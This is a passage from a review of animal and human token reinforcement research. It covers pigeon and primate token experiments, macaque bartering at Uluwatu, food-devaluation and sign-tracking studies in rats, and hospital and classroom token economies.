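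In one experiment the birds had little water but unlimited grain at home, and they spent 92% of their white tokens on water. On the food side they earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, which is unsurprising because only the white tokens available there bought water. On the water side, red and white tokens both bought water and took one peck to earn, so a preference for white would suggest that it had extra value. Four of the six birds tended to prefer white, doing so in 18 of their 22 conditions. The mean ratio of white to red tokens earned was 3.65, but individual birds' ratios ranged from 0.35 to 10.04, and without the most extreme bird the mean would be about 2.4.

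It isn't clear that the second use made white tokens more attractive. The birds had exchanged white tokens for water on both sides of the chamber and red tokens on only one side, so white tokens had the longer history of being exchanged for water. The birds' two-sided training had also begun with white tokens that could be exchanged only for water.

In the other experiment, DeFulio and colleagues raised the price, in pecks, of either the white tokens or the red and green ones while the rest stayed at one peck, first with thirsty birds and then with hungry ones. Hungry birds stopped earning red and green tokens altogether by the time each required 25 pecks. A similar drop for white tokens took up to 100 pecks. The researchers calculated elasticity, the percentage change in tokens earned divided by the percentage change in price, and found that demand for white tokens was less elastic in all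 11 comparisons.

That index is hard to interpret when the highest peck requirements differ. A bird that gives up completely scores $-100/2400 \approx -0.04$ if the requirement rose from 1 to 25 pecks, and $-100/9900 \approx -0.01$ if it rose from 1 to 100, so it looks less sensitive to the requirement only because the experiment tested a higher one. The raw comparison at 25 pecks is better evidence, but the layout also favored white tokens there. When the water side was active, a hungry pigeon could earn food only through white tokens, however many pecks they required. When red and green tokens required many pecks, it could switch to white tokens for one peck on either side.

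Skinner claimed that generalized reinforcers depend less on any one need. The white tokens support this in a modest sense, because they still worked as reinforcers when the birds' needs changed. Thirsty birds spent them mainly on water and hungry birds almost entirely on food. White tokens also replaced more specialized tokens. Hungry birds earned similar numbers of food tokens and white tokens when both required few responses, then shifted to white tokens as food tokens required more (Tan and Hackenberg, 2015). The same happened with water tokens, to a lesser degree.

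The stronger claim, that a generalized token can work without any particular deprivation, remains untested. These pigeons were deprived of only one thing at a time, for months, and DeFulio and colleagues concede that their white tokens may be closer to tokens for a single need. A better test would change what the bird is deprived of between earning and spending the tokens, or not deprive it of anything. In 2017 Andrade still described the analysis of generalized reinforcement as "in its infancy".

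### Exchange rates among capuchins

An animal that values tokens for the foods it can exchange them for should rank the tokens as it ranks the foods. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008) tested this with five monkeys in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*. They first offered each monkey different amounts of two foods to find the ratio at which it chose them equally often. In one session, a Cheerio was worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple, and a piece of pineapple was worth 2.4 Rice Krispies. If the monkey's preferences were consistent, or transitive, a Cheerio should be worth $0.9 \times 2.4 \approx 2.2$ Rice Krispies, and the ratio measured from its choices between those two foods was 2.2. Preferences were transitive in 23 of the 24 sessions in which the researchers could measure all three ratios.

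The researchers then replaced the foods with tokens. In 12 of 25 sessions they could again measure all three ratios, and all 12 passed. In the other 13, the monkey always took the same kind of token in at least one pairing, so they could not measure that ratio. The monkey may still have been consistent. In one such session, a token of the best kind was worth 2.8 of the middle kind, which was worth 4.3 of the lowest, so the best should have been worth about 12 of the lowest. The experimenters offered no more than six.

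The exchange rates did change, with the better item in a pair worth relatively more as a token than as food. Addessi and colleagues calculated this from the 12 measurable sessions, which came from only four monkeys, with five sessions from a single animal. They had to leave out the sessions with the most one-sided choices, so the real gap may be larger.

Delay could partly explain why the monkeys chose a high-value token over several low-value ones that would have brought more food. They handed tokens back one at a time, at a few seconds each, so a pile of low-value tokens brought food slowly. They may also have focused on which type of token was best and given too little attention to the number of tokens. Beran and Parrish describe an experiment that suggests this. Ten capuchins could take either one token worth three pieces of food or between one and five tokens worth one piece each. Four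 monkeys chose whichever option brought more food. Four others preferred the high-value token even to four or five low-value ones, and the remaining two chose the larger number of tokens even when it brought less food.

Chimpanzees can misjudge the total value of a set of tokens. Two chimpanzees learned that eggs of different colors held different amounts of food, and they could correctly compare two eggs holding four pieces each with six visible pieces. But when they chose between sets of eggs, they took the most valuable color even over three or four eggs of a less valuable one. Chimpanzees tested by Brosnan and de Waal (2005) learned which token stood for the better food, but did not learn to consistently return the token that matched the reward on offer.

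In the reverse-reward task, an animal has to point to the smaller of two amounts to receive the larger. Chimpanzees do badly at this with food because they can't stop themselves from choosing the bigger pile. They succeed when printed numerals stand for the amounts. When one token stands for each piece of food, however, both chimpanzees and capuchins choose the bigger pile, even though they can't eat the tokens and end up with less food. This is some of the best evidence that a pile of tokens can attract an animal in its own right at the moment of choice. Habit could also explain the choice, since more tokens do bring more food in nearly every other setting.

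### Robbing and bartering at a Balinese temple

Laboratory animals get their tokens from experimenters, but long-tailed macaques around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali steal theirs. They snatch glasses, hats, shoes and phones from visitors and return them when temple staff offer food. For *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021), Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed the monkeys on 273 days. An object's value to a monkey depends on how much people want it back. People tried to barter for 98.7% of stolen electronic devices and wallets, 90.6% of glasses, about three quarters of hats and shoes, and only 8.4% of empty containers.

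Only the older monkeys reliably chose the more valuable object. The experimenters put a hat or a shoe at one end of a tray and something more valuable, a phone or a pair of glasses, at the other. They tested five monkeys from each age group 16 times each. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials, subadults (roughly, adolescents) in 68, and juveniles in 45, which is close to chance. Repeated trials with the same monkey aren't independent, but the gap between juveniles and the older groups is large. Thefts from visitors followed a similar pattern, and ease of stealing did not obviously explain it, though the researchers could compare only six kinds of object.

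| | Juveniles | Subadults | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts that succeeded | 39.1% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| Barter attempts that succeeded | 72.4% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Chose the more valuable object | 45 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 70 of 80 |

Leca and colleagues attribute the differences to learning by practice. They acknowledge that strength probably helps with robbery, because it takes some force to pull a sandal off a tourist's foot, but it can't account for the choices on the tray. Older monkeys also received more offers of food before giving back a phone or glasses than before giving back a hat or a shoe. This may be partly because staff presumably try harder to recover a phone. But adults holding a high-value object also chose to turn down their least favorite food more often, which was the monkeys' decision rather than the staff's.

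### Offering things that buy nothing

A capuchin called Trader became famous at the San Diego zoo for offering visitors straw, stones and bits of wood in return for peanuts. A psychologist bought him and taught him to exchange colored chips for different foods. Trader kept handing over green chips, which bought bread that he wouldn't eat, and sometimes yellow ones, which bought nothing. Natural History concluded that he traded "just for the sake of making a deal". If so, he had come to value exchange itself.

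A simpler explanation is that zoo visitors had rewarded Trader for whatever he happened to pick up. They presumably didn't reward him every time, and an animal rewarded only some of the time is slow to give up when the rewards stop. In the laboratory, the experimenter held out a hand and asked him for something. Trader mostly offered the worthless chips after eating a lot of his favorite food, when a good chip was worth little more to him than a bad one. When the experimenter accepted one object after another without rewarding him, Trader screamed and beat the floor with his heels, so he evidently expected a reward.

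Capuchins in a later study mostly stopped handing over worthless tokens. De Petrillo and colleagues took tokens that six monkeys had once exchanged for peanuts and kept asking for them without giving food in return, until each monkey had ignored three requests in a row in at least three consecutive sessions. They then scattered 40 objects on the floor, 20 of which could be exchanged for food, and asked for one every 15 seconds. The monkeys handed over far more of the good tokens, including a kind that was new to the study, than of the worthless ones. Still, even monkeys that knew the difference sometimes offered worthless objects when the good tokens had run out and the experimenter kept asking. At least one session reached a thirty-first exchange, so at least 11 of the objects handed over in it earned no food.

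Crows seem unlikely to have a natural sense of trade. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* (Horn, Zewald and colleagues, 2021), the crows needed between 3 and 11 months of individual training to swap bottle tops for dog food, and three others never learned. People who feed crows occasionally find buttons or other trinkets near the food, and some take them for gifts or payment, but a bird that drops something near a feeder and then finds food could learn from that alone to do it again. Raccoons and pigs have shown the reverse problem with coins that would have bought them food. The raccoons clung to their coins, and the pigs kept dropping theirs and rooting at them.

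Skinner had a similar reply to writers who saw symbolic thought in a chimpanzee's use of poker chips. He recalls in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* that he conditioned a rat to do much the same thing. Putting a chip in a slot for food is therefore not evidence that chimpanzees think symbolically, although they may still do so.

### Reinforcers or signposts

For Skinner, a token does what food does and strengthens whatever the animal did just before getting it. On another view, tokens affect behavior because they signal where and when food is coming. Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction theory, from 1969, keeps the idea of a conditioned reinforcer but makes its strength depend on

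$$\frac{T - t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the average time to food from the start of a cycle and $t$ is the time still left when the stimulus appears. Suppose a pigeon has to earn four tokens at ten seconds each and eats right after the fourth. The first token appears with 30 of the 40 seconds left and scores 0.25, and the third appears with 10 seconds left and scores 0.75. So the bird should start slowly and speed up, as Kelleher's chimpanzees and Hackenberg's pigeons did. The formula leaves out the amount of food, however. It can't explain why Wolfe's chimpanzees came to prefer blue chips, which bought two grapes, to white ones, which bought one.

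Timothy Shahan argued in 2010 that conditioned reinforcers may not strengthen behavior. He proposed that they work like signposts, which an animal follows because they lead to food. His account fits a puzzling result. When animals get food more often for a response, they respond faster and their responding is harder to disrupt, for instance by feeding them beforehand. More conditioned reinforcement has only made them respond faster. The signpost account also fits the rats that slightly preferred a lever without token lights. If the lights had strengthened behavior, they should have made the other lever more attractive.

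Animals can learn a token's value without earning anything with it. In *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*, Bevacqua, Cerasti and colleagues (2013) let two monkeys watch a person trade tokens and eat the apple received for one of them. On their first try with a new pair of tokens, the monkeys picked the rewarded one 68% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their own choice of that token had not yet brought them food. The person had handled the rewarded token more often, which may have drawn the monkeys' attention to it, so Bevacqua and colleagues ran a further test on one monkey with both tokens handled equally.

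Other findings fit the strengthening view better. The chimpanzees that chose the best color of egg over a larger total behaved as if each color had gained value from past rewards. If they had used the eggs purely as information about food, they should have taken the larger total. Cowles's chimpanzees and Sousa and Matsuzawa's learned new discriminations with tokens as their only immediate reward, as expected if tokens are reinforcers. But a token also signals that the choice was correct and that food will follow, so tokens acting only as signposts could have produced the same learning.

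The experiment by DeFulio and colleagues doesn't settle whether tokens strengthen pecking or only serve as signals either. Without lamps, the pigeons lost both a possible reinforcer for pecking and their only visible count of what they had earned. DeFulio and colleagues interpreted the result as evidence that the lamps served as signals. A more direct test is to deliver tokens on the same timetable as before, regardless of what the bird does. Pigeons in this test pecked less, but stopped only when the experimenters removed the tokens entirely. The drop suggests that it matters whether pecking produces the token, as the strengthening view requires. The remaining pecking suggests that the sight of a token linked with food can prompt pecking by itself. But the drop could also occur if tokens were only signals, because a bird has less reason to peck when the signal appears without it.

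Temporal-difference learning is compatible with both views. The prediction error on getting a token strengthens whatever the actor has just done, and it is close to what Fantino's formula measures. A planner can instead use the token as a guide to where the food is. Researchers can tell the two apart by devaluing the food and seeing whether the animal still works for tokens.

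## Whether a cue keeps its value after the reward is spoiled

An animal that wants a token only for the food it buys should stop working for the token once that food has made the animal sick. The clearest tests of this idea use a light or a sound, which the animal can turn on but can't keep or spend.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, tested this in rats. They first showed the rats a visual cue followed by sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and turns them against what they have just tasted. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that turned on the cue but never delivered sugar, and the rats still learned to press it.

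Pressing earned the rats only a signal for sugar, which they no longer wanted. They learned to press after the sickness, so the pressing could not have been a habit formed while they still liked sugar.

### How strong the evidence is

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, ran a similar test on 11 hungry rats. A 30-second cue came with three flavored sugar pellets, and a control cue had no such link with food. Some rats then ate the pellets in their home cages and got a lithium chloride injection immediately afterward. The others got their injections on the same days but ate the pellets on different days, so they had no reason to associate the pellets with illness. After two or three rounds, the first group refused to eat the pellets.

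For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One turned on the food cue for one second after an average of two responses, and the other did the same for the control cue. The rats responded more for the food cue ($F(1,26) = 4.515$, $p = 0.043$). Devaluation had no detectable effect on how much they responded or on their preference for the food cue ($p > 0.621$).

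The lack of a detectable effect is only weak evidence that devaluation did nothing. With eleven rats split into groups of five or six, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, so it could have missed a considerable drop in responding.

The 26 in $F(1,26)$ is also puzzling. It should be the number of independent observations left for estimating random variation, but eleven rats with two response totals each would leave at most 18, and comparing each rat with itself would leave 9. With 9, the same $F$ would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Burke and colleagues may have counted several sessions from one rat as independent observations, or included other animals.

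Another experiment in the same work makes the finding more credible. Burke and colleagues damaged the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues predict, in 12 rats and gave 12 others sham surgery. The sham group again preferred the response that produced the food cue, and devaluation again made no detectable difference. The rats with damage had learned normally that the cue predicted food, and they rejected the pellets after the sickness, but they showed no preference for the food cue. In several of these rats the damage extended into the neighboring central nucleus, so the experiment can't show which tissue mattered.

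### Knowing the flavor and knowing that something good is coming

A rat might learn that a cue predicts banana pellets in particular, or only that something good is coming. If banana pellets then make the rat sick, the cue should lose more value in the first case than in the second. To separate these two kinds of learning, Burke and colleagues used a variant of blocking, the effect in which an animal learns little about a new cue because an old one already predicts the food.

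The pairings of cues and flavors varied between rats, but in one version a house light predicted banana pellets and a cue light predicted grape. The experimenters then added a tone to the house light and a noise to the cue light, and followed both combinations with banana pellets. The tone added no information, because the house light already predicted banana. The noise came with a change in flavor, from grape to banana, but not in how good the food was. Separate tests had shown that rats liked the flavors equally but could tell them apart, since a rat that had eaten its fill of one preferred the other.

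The rats responded more for the noise than for the tone ($p = 0.006$), and about as much for the noise as for a fully trained light. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which tracks only how much reward is coming, they should have learned nothing about either sound. A cue can therefore be worth working for because of the particular food it predicts, even when blocking should have kept it from gaining general value. The group had only five rats, though, so the similar responding for the noise and the light is weak evidence that the two were equally effective.

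In a companion study published in 2008, the same laboratory damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Burke and colleagues reported that these rats worked normally for a fully trained cue but not for a cue like the noise. In undamaged rats, devaluing the food eliminated responding for the noise-like cue. This is an important check on the earlier null results because it shows that spoiling the food can stop rats from working for a cue whose value depends only on knowledge of the food. An ordinary cue apparently keeps its more general value after devaluation.

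That general value seems to depend on the cue's history. *Preconditioned cues have no value* reports an experiment that used sensory preconditioning, in which the experimenter pairs two neutral cues and only later pairs one of them with food. Rats pressed more to get a cue that had come before food than to get an unrewarded one. But they pressed no more for a cue linked to food only through another cue than for its own control. Temporal-difference learning predicts this result, because when the rats learned that one cue led to the other, the second cue had no value yet to pass back to the first.

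### Cues that predict other cues

Reversing that order produces second-order conditioning. The animal first learns that a light predicts food, and then that a tone predicts the light. The light already has value when it is paired with the tone, so the tone can acquire value from it.

In work by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli describes, experimenters trained animals this way and then devalued the food. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, the cue further from the food. This seems backward if an animal reasons from the tone to the light and from the light to the food.

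The result makes more sense if the animal learned different things about the two cues. Food arrived after the light, so the animal could learn which food the light predicted and use that knowledge once the food became disgusting. The tone came with the light and whatever excitement the light produced, but never with food. The animal may have linked the tone to that excitement, and making the food disgusting wouldn't change that link. A similar result with fear supports this explanation. Rats learned that one cue predicted a shock and that a second cue predicted the first. The experimenters then repeated the first cue without the shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second cue.

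These results largely match what we would expect from cached values. Like the token in the worked example, the tone could keep its value because Rescorla's animals had not yet been able to learn that it now led to a light they no longer cared about. The light is harder to explain with cached values alone, because it lost its effect before the animals had experienced it with the spoiled food.

The light lost its effect, whereas rats still worked for a food cue after devaluation, even though that cue was also only one step from food. This may be because the experiments measured different behavior. Rescorla observed the animals' conditioned responses to the cue, while Parkinson and colleagues and Burke and colleagues measured work to turn a cue on. An animal may need to know what a particular food is like to get ready for it, but not to work for its cue. According to Rigoli, nobody has yet tested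 whether an animal will learn a new action for a second-order cue after devaluation, although that would be the natural comparison.

### Early and late steps in a chain

Distance from the reward also matters for actions. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence to get water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half the reverse. The rats then had a single half-hour session in which the same sequence earned sugar water. Eight got lithium chloride immediately afterward, and the other eight got it six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown was too long to make rats avoid the sugar.

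The next day, neither action produced anything. The rats that had been sick right after the sugar performed the late action less often than the delayed group, but performed the early action just as often.

A second experiment showed that the early action does depend on the food's current value, although the first result had looked like another case of second-order conditioning. Balleine and colleagues made 16 new rats sick immediately after the sugar session. The next day they removed the lever and chain and gave half the rats 30 small servings of sugar water, while the other half got plain water. When the lever and chain came back, the rats that had tasted the sugar again performed the early action less than the rats that had tasted only water. The two groups performed the late action about equally often.

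A cached value for the early action could not have changed during the tasting, because the rats had nothing to press or pull. The early action must have depended in some way on what the rats knew about the sugar, and they didn't learn that it was now unpleasant until they tasted it again. Similarly, Balleine's rats that pressed for food when full had never eaten that food on a full stomach. The tasting took place in the test chamber, so it could have turned the rats against the whole place. In that case the late action should have fallen too, although it may already have been too low to fall much further.

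Balleine and colleagues think the sight of the lever or chain gives rats extra motivation to perform the late action, because they have learned to associate it with the sugar that comes right after. Sickness removes this motivation at once. The early action gets little of it and depends on the value the rats remember from tasting the sugar. In support, they cite an experiment in which a separately trained food cue made rats perform the late action more often but had no effect on the early one. They also consider a simpler possibility, that the late action is tied to the sugar's most noticeable features and the early action to vaguer ones. These vaguer features would lose their appeal only when the rat meets them alongside the features it now hates.

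Their result helps reconcile older experiments that seemed to disagree. Rescorla found that rats pressed a lever less after a single bout of sickness, while Balleine and Dickinson found that they did so only after tasting the food again. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, the rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, so the lever press was an early step. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so the lever press was the last step.

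An animal that keeps working after devaluation may not have tasted the spoiled food, so the experimenter has to check. Burke and colleagues' rats ate the pellets in more than one session before refusing them, so ignorance of how the pellets now tasted is a poor explanation for their continued work.

### Approaching the cue instead of the food

When a lever slides out of the wall a few seconds before food drops into a cup elsewhere, some rats go to the cup and wait. Others go to the lever and sniff, lick or bite it, though this has no effect on the food. Psychologists call approaching the cup goal-tracking and approaching the lever sign-tracking, and many rats do both.

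In sign-tracking, a cue seems to become attractive in itself. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) tested this with 48 rats in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*. In each trial, a lever came out for eight seconds while a light flashed, and then the rat received sugar water whatever it had done. After training, the experimenters gave half of the rats sugar water in their home cages and immediately injected them with lithium chloride, which made them sick. The other rats got the drink and the injection on different days. The experimenters then presented the lever again without sugar water.

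Rats that had learned to dislike the sugar touched the lever more than before. They tended to visit the cup less, but across the whole group this drop was not statistically significant. Nearly all the change came from rats that had gone mainly to the cup in training. These rats may have turned to the lever because they no longer had much reason to visit the cup. Rats that had preferred the lever did not significantly change either behavior.

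Few of these rats were strong sign-trackers, so Morrison and colleagues split them at the median, and many in the "sign-tracking" half still spent more effort on the cup than on the lever. This makes the result less convincing. However, Rode, Moghaddam and Morrison (2020), in *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like*, repeated the test with 39 adult rats that, overall, clearly preferred the lever. After devaluation, they visited the cup less, but their lever pressing did not change significantly. In 32 adolescent rats, devaluation reduced visits to the cup and increased lever pressing. Morrison took part in both studies, so they are not independent.

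Both studies made the rats sick only once and tested them before they had tasted the sugar again. The rats stopped going to the cup, the last step before eating, but kept going to the lever, which came earlier. Balleine and colleagues' rats showed the same pattern until they had tasted the sugar again. Sign-tracking could therefore have seemed resistant partly because the rats didn't yet know how bad the sugar had become. Balleine and colleagues' theory doesn't support this explanation, because it implies that any response to a cue for food should weaken as soon as the food has made the animal sick.

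Brain recordings also suggest that the lever's effect depends partly on the food. Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens*, recorded from neurons in the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine and helps drive animals toward rewards. They repeatedly let some rats eat pellets and then made them sick, until the rats refused the pellets. Neurons that normally fired in response to the lever then fired much less, while neurons that normally fell silent still did. The rats ate these pellets in the recording chamber, so they may have come to dislike the chamber as well.

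Devaluation has reduced sign-tracking under other procedures. Morrison and colleagues describe an older experiment by Cleland and Davey with two levers and two kinds of food, in which the experimenters repeatedly switched which lever predicted which food. Devaluing a food reduced contact with its lever. Frequent switching gives an animal a reason to track which food each lever predicts, and it may keep using that knowledge after a food is devalued. An animal that has only seen one lever and one food doesn't need that knowledge.

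Differences between individual rats complicate the experiments on pressing for cues. Earlier research found that a lever that predicts food becomes an effective conditioned reinforcer only for sign-trackers. With five or six rats per group, one or two extra sign-trackers in one group could hide an effect of devaluation or create a false one. What a rat approaches also doesn't reliably show why it does so. In Morrison and colleagues' sign-trackers, visits to the cup were as insensitive to devaluation as visits to the lever, so the cup may have become another attractive cue for these rats.

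### Why the raccoons wouldn't let go of their coins

Sign-tracking may explain some famous failures of animal training. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described animals that learned a task for food and then got worse at it.

The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. When given one coin, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and pulled it back out before letting go. When given two, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes and kept dipping them into the box. The rubbing grew worse although it was not rewarded, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

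Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They were quick at first, but after some weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help, and one pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food in a day.

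The pigs' behavior is easier to explain if the coin had become a cue for food and drew the behavior that the animal normally directs at food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, and pigs root for their food. In the laboratory, rats tend to lick a lever that predicts a liquid and bite one that predicts something solid. A calculation of the coin's worth doesn't explain the behavior, because the coin's only use was to buy food and playing with it delayed the food. The cue explanation also fits the timing, because every successful deposit pairs the coin with food again. Hunger should make the problem worse, since a hungrier animal should respond more strongly to a cue for food.

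The Brelands instead proposed instinctive drift, in which learned behavior gradually gives way to instinctive behavior when the two are similar. The explanations are compatible, since learning could determine which object an animal treats as food while instinct determines what the animal does with it. One of their examples fits sign-tracking particularly well. Chickens had learned to pull a loop that swung a toy bat, and they got food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept them away from the ball. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, though they had never earned food by touching it.

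Another example shows that pairing with food doesn't fully explain how animals treat a cue. Chickens that had to peck plastic capsules off a slide usually did well while the capsules lay still. Once the capsules rolled toward them, about a fifth of the chickens began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, apparently because of the movement.

Breland and Breland had no control animals that handled coins without ever getting food for them, so raccoons may rub any small object they hold. The coin studies show that a token can interfere with getting the food it buys. Because the food was still good, they don't show whether the token would have stayed attractive if the food had gone bad.

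### An end in itself, or an outdated estimate

Rats pressed a lever for a cue after sugar had made them sick, and Rigoli takes this as proof that an animal can come to want a cue for its own sake. On this account, the cue's cached value has become part of the rat's reward function, so the rat chooses the lever because it wants the cue, regardless of what has happened to the food.

This argument is stronger because the lever is new. A rat can't have a cached value for pressing a lever it has never pressed, so the pressing isn't a leftover habit. But the cue can still have a cached value, which is enough to explain the pressing. Turning on a cue that still has value produces a positive prediction error, as an agent's first lift of the handle for a token does, and this error strengthens pressing without any reward. An ordinary model-free agent would therefore learn the new action after devaluation,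 even though its reward function assigns nothing to the cue. The rats' behavior shows that the cue had kept some value, but not that they wanted it as an end.

If the value is merely stale, it should decline as the cue keeps appearing with nothing after it. With a learning rate of 0.5, a cue that started at 0.9 would be worth less than 0.06 after four appearances. The sham-operated rats in the amygdala experiment seem to contradict this, because their preference for the food cue grew over three days of testing. But Burke and colleagues measured preference as

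$$\frac{R_+ - R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

where $R_+$ is the number of responses for the food cue and $R_-$ the number for the control cue. If $R_+$ falls from 60 to 30 while $R_-$ falls from 40 to 10, the preference rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although responding for the food cue has halved. The rats may also have been slow to learn that the cue no longer predicted food. It had lasted 30 seconds in training and lasted only one second in the test, so a short flash without pellets may not have contradicted what they had learned.

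The rats might also still value the cue as a means to food after devaluation. They learned from the sickness to avoid one food, but they were still hungry, and other foods were still good. If a cue signals something good without specifying what, a rat may press because it hopes for food of some kind. Devaluing a single flavor can't rule this out. Feeding the animal until it wants no food at all would be a better test, provided it had previously experienced the cue's food when full.

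Second-order cues don't settle the question either. When a light predicts food and a tone predicts the light, Rigoli thinks the animal values the light both for itself and as a means to food, but values the tone only for itself. On that view, the tone should keep its effect when the food turns bad. But it would also keep its effect if the animal simply had no reason to update the tone's value.

A better test would use food that is still good. An animal that valued a cue as an end would gain from both the cue and the food, so it should prefer food with the cue to the same food after the same wait without it, even if the cue provides no useful information. A cached value adds no such bonus, because it is only a forecast of the food. The rats' slight preference for a lever without token lights is some evidence against a bonus, although the lights may have been unattractive early on because of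 what they signalled.

For now, the stale-value explanation is the simpler of the two, because it accounts for the new lever pressing and the second-order results using only ordinary value learning. It doesn't explain why animals worked for the noise that predicted a flavor, or why tasting sugar affected an early action, since both require animals to know more about the food than a single number. Long training might also matter, because actions practiced for a long time resist devaluation more than recently learned ones. Rigoli suggests that the same may be true of cues, but this still needs testing.

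### Extinction and the return of old responses

The simple learning rules treat extinction as a correction to the old estimate, and nothing remains of that estimate once it reaches zero. But extinguished responses can return, which suggests that the old learning often survives. When responses return in a different chamber, psychologists usually call this renewal, although Rigoli calls it reinstatement. Responses also return after a delay, and some researchers think the passage of time itself acts as a change of context.

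Renewal, the return of an extinguished cue's value in a new place, can happen even if the animal doesn't value the cue as an end in itself. Suppose an animal estimates value by adding up weights for everything present, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The cue has a weight of 0.9 and the chamber a weight of 0. During extinction, the food stops coming, and both weights fall by the same amount on each trial. Learning stops when they add up to zero, which leaves the cue at 0.45 and the chamber at −0.45. In a new chamber with a weight of 0, the cue is worth 0.45, half of its original value, because the old chamber's negative weight no longer offsets it.

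Extinction is therefore a less decisive test of whether a cue's value is merely out of date or the cue has become an end in itself. A cue that no longer motivates an animal in the extinction chamber may still have some value, and a response that returns elsewhere may reflect an estimate that experience only partly corrected. Repeating extinction in several chambers should help, because the animal would associate the missing food less with any one place and the cue's own weight should fall further.

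Some responses to cues fade more slowly than others. Morrison and colleagues cite two studies in which sign-tracking was much harder to extinguish than goal-tracking. Duffer and colleagues found that, within a single session without food, neurons excited by the lever responded less and less, while those inhibited by it did not show this decline. The inhibition might be a trace of the original learning that could help the response return later, or it might be unrelated to the cue's value. Recording from the same neurons when the animal encounters the lever in a new chamber would help distinguish these possibilities.

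## Human token economies and money

Most of the evidence on human token economies comes from studies in which staff stop giving tokens, give them regardless of behavior, or give tokens that could never be exchanged for anything. These studies show clearly that tokens affect behavior, but they reveal less about whether people want tokens for their own sake. Researchers do not test this by making people sick so that a reward loses its value.

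### Ayllon and Azrin's hospital ward

*The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (Ayllon and Azrin, 1965) described a token economy on a ward for long-term female patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Patients earned tokens by washing, dressing and brushing their teeth, and by doing jobs such as serving meals, cleaning and helping in the laundry. Ayllon and Azrin chose the backup reinforcers by watching what patients did most often when free to do it. Patients could spend tokens on a choice of bedroom or dining companions, a walk in the grounds, a talk with the chaplain, a film, and candy or cigarettes from the ward store.

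In one of the six experiments, 44 patients worked a total of about 45 hours a day while they earned tokens for their jobs. For the next 20 days they received tokens whether they worked or not, and the total fell almost to zero. The hours recovered once tokens depended on work again.

Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, offers a formula that explains this collapse. If other conditions stay the same, the average learning signal for an action is proportional to

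$$\Delta P = P(\text{token} \mid \text{work}) - P(\text{token} \mid \text{no work})$$

When patients had to work for tokens, $\Delta P$ was close to 1. When every patient got tokens whether or not they worked, it was 0, because being on the ward was enough to get them. The free tokens still bought the same walks and cigarettes, so they may have kept their full value. The result shows that most patients didn't find the jobs worth doing unpaid, but it can't show why they wanted the tokens. Even a patient who valued tokens for their own sake had no reason to work for them once they were free.

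Giving tokens only for particular behavior went against hospital custom. Atthowe (1981) described another early program, in which tokens bought cigarettes and passes, and recalled nurses who believed in giving "tender loving care" whatever a patient did. The law also came to limit tokens to buying extras in Alabama, where a federal court held in *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972) that patients were entitled to basics such as a comfortable bed, proper meals and visitors.

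A token loses value if people can get its backup reinforcers without spending tokens. In *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, Kim, Shawler and Gilroy (2026) call an economy closed if people can get the reinforcer only by earning it, and open if they can also get it elsewhere. They found that researchers working with autistic people and people with developmental disabilities had rarely tested how much this difference matters.

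### How well token programs work

Reviews of classroom token economies find large average effects. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Token Economy Practices in K-5 Educational Settings* (2021) covers 24 studies from kindergarten to fifth grade and reports large effects in both general and special education classes. Across 28 classroom studies published between 1980 and 2014, with 90 participants, the average effect was 0.82 on an index that compares sessions before and after the tokens began.

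That index measures how consistently behavior improved, not how much. If we ignore ties and a correction for existing trends, a score of 0.82 means that behavior was better with tokens in 91% of the comparisons and worse in 9%. A child whose time on task rose from a steady 50% to a steady 55% would get the maximum score of 1.

The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. *A systematic evaluation of token economies as a classroom management tool* (Maggin, Chafouleas and colleagues, 2011) checked the research against the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates evidence on education. The measured effects were promising, but the review concluded that there was not enough evidence to call token economies an evidence-based practice. Many studies follow only a few children, and researchers may be less likely to publish results from a program that failed.

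Ivy, Meindl and colleagues (2017), in *Token Economy*, reviewed 96 articles published between 2000 and 2015 and found that only 18 (19%) described all the main parts of the program well enough for someone else to repeat it. If an article omits the exchange schedule or the prices, readers cannot tell whether a weak result came from the tokens, an unattractive store or a long wait to spend them.

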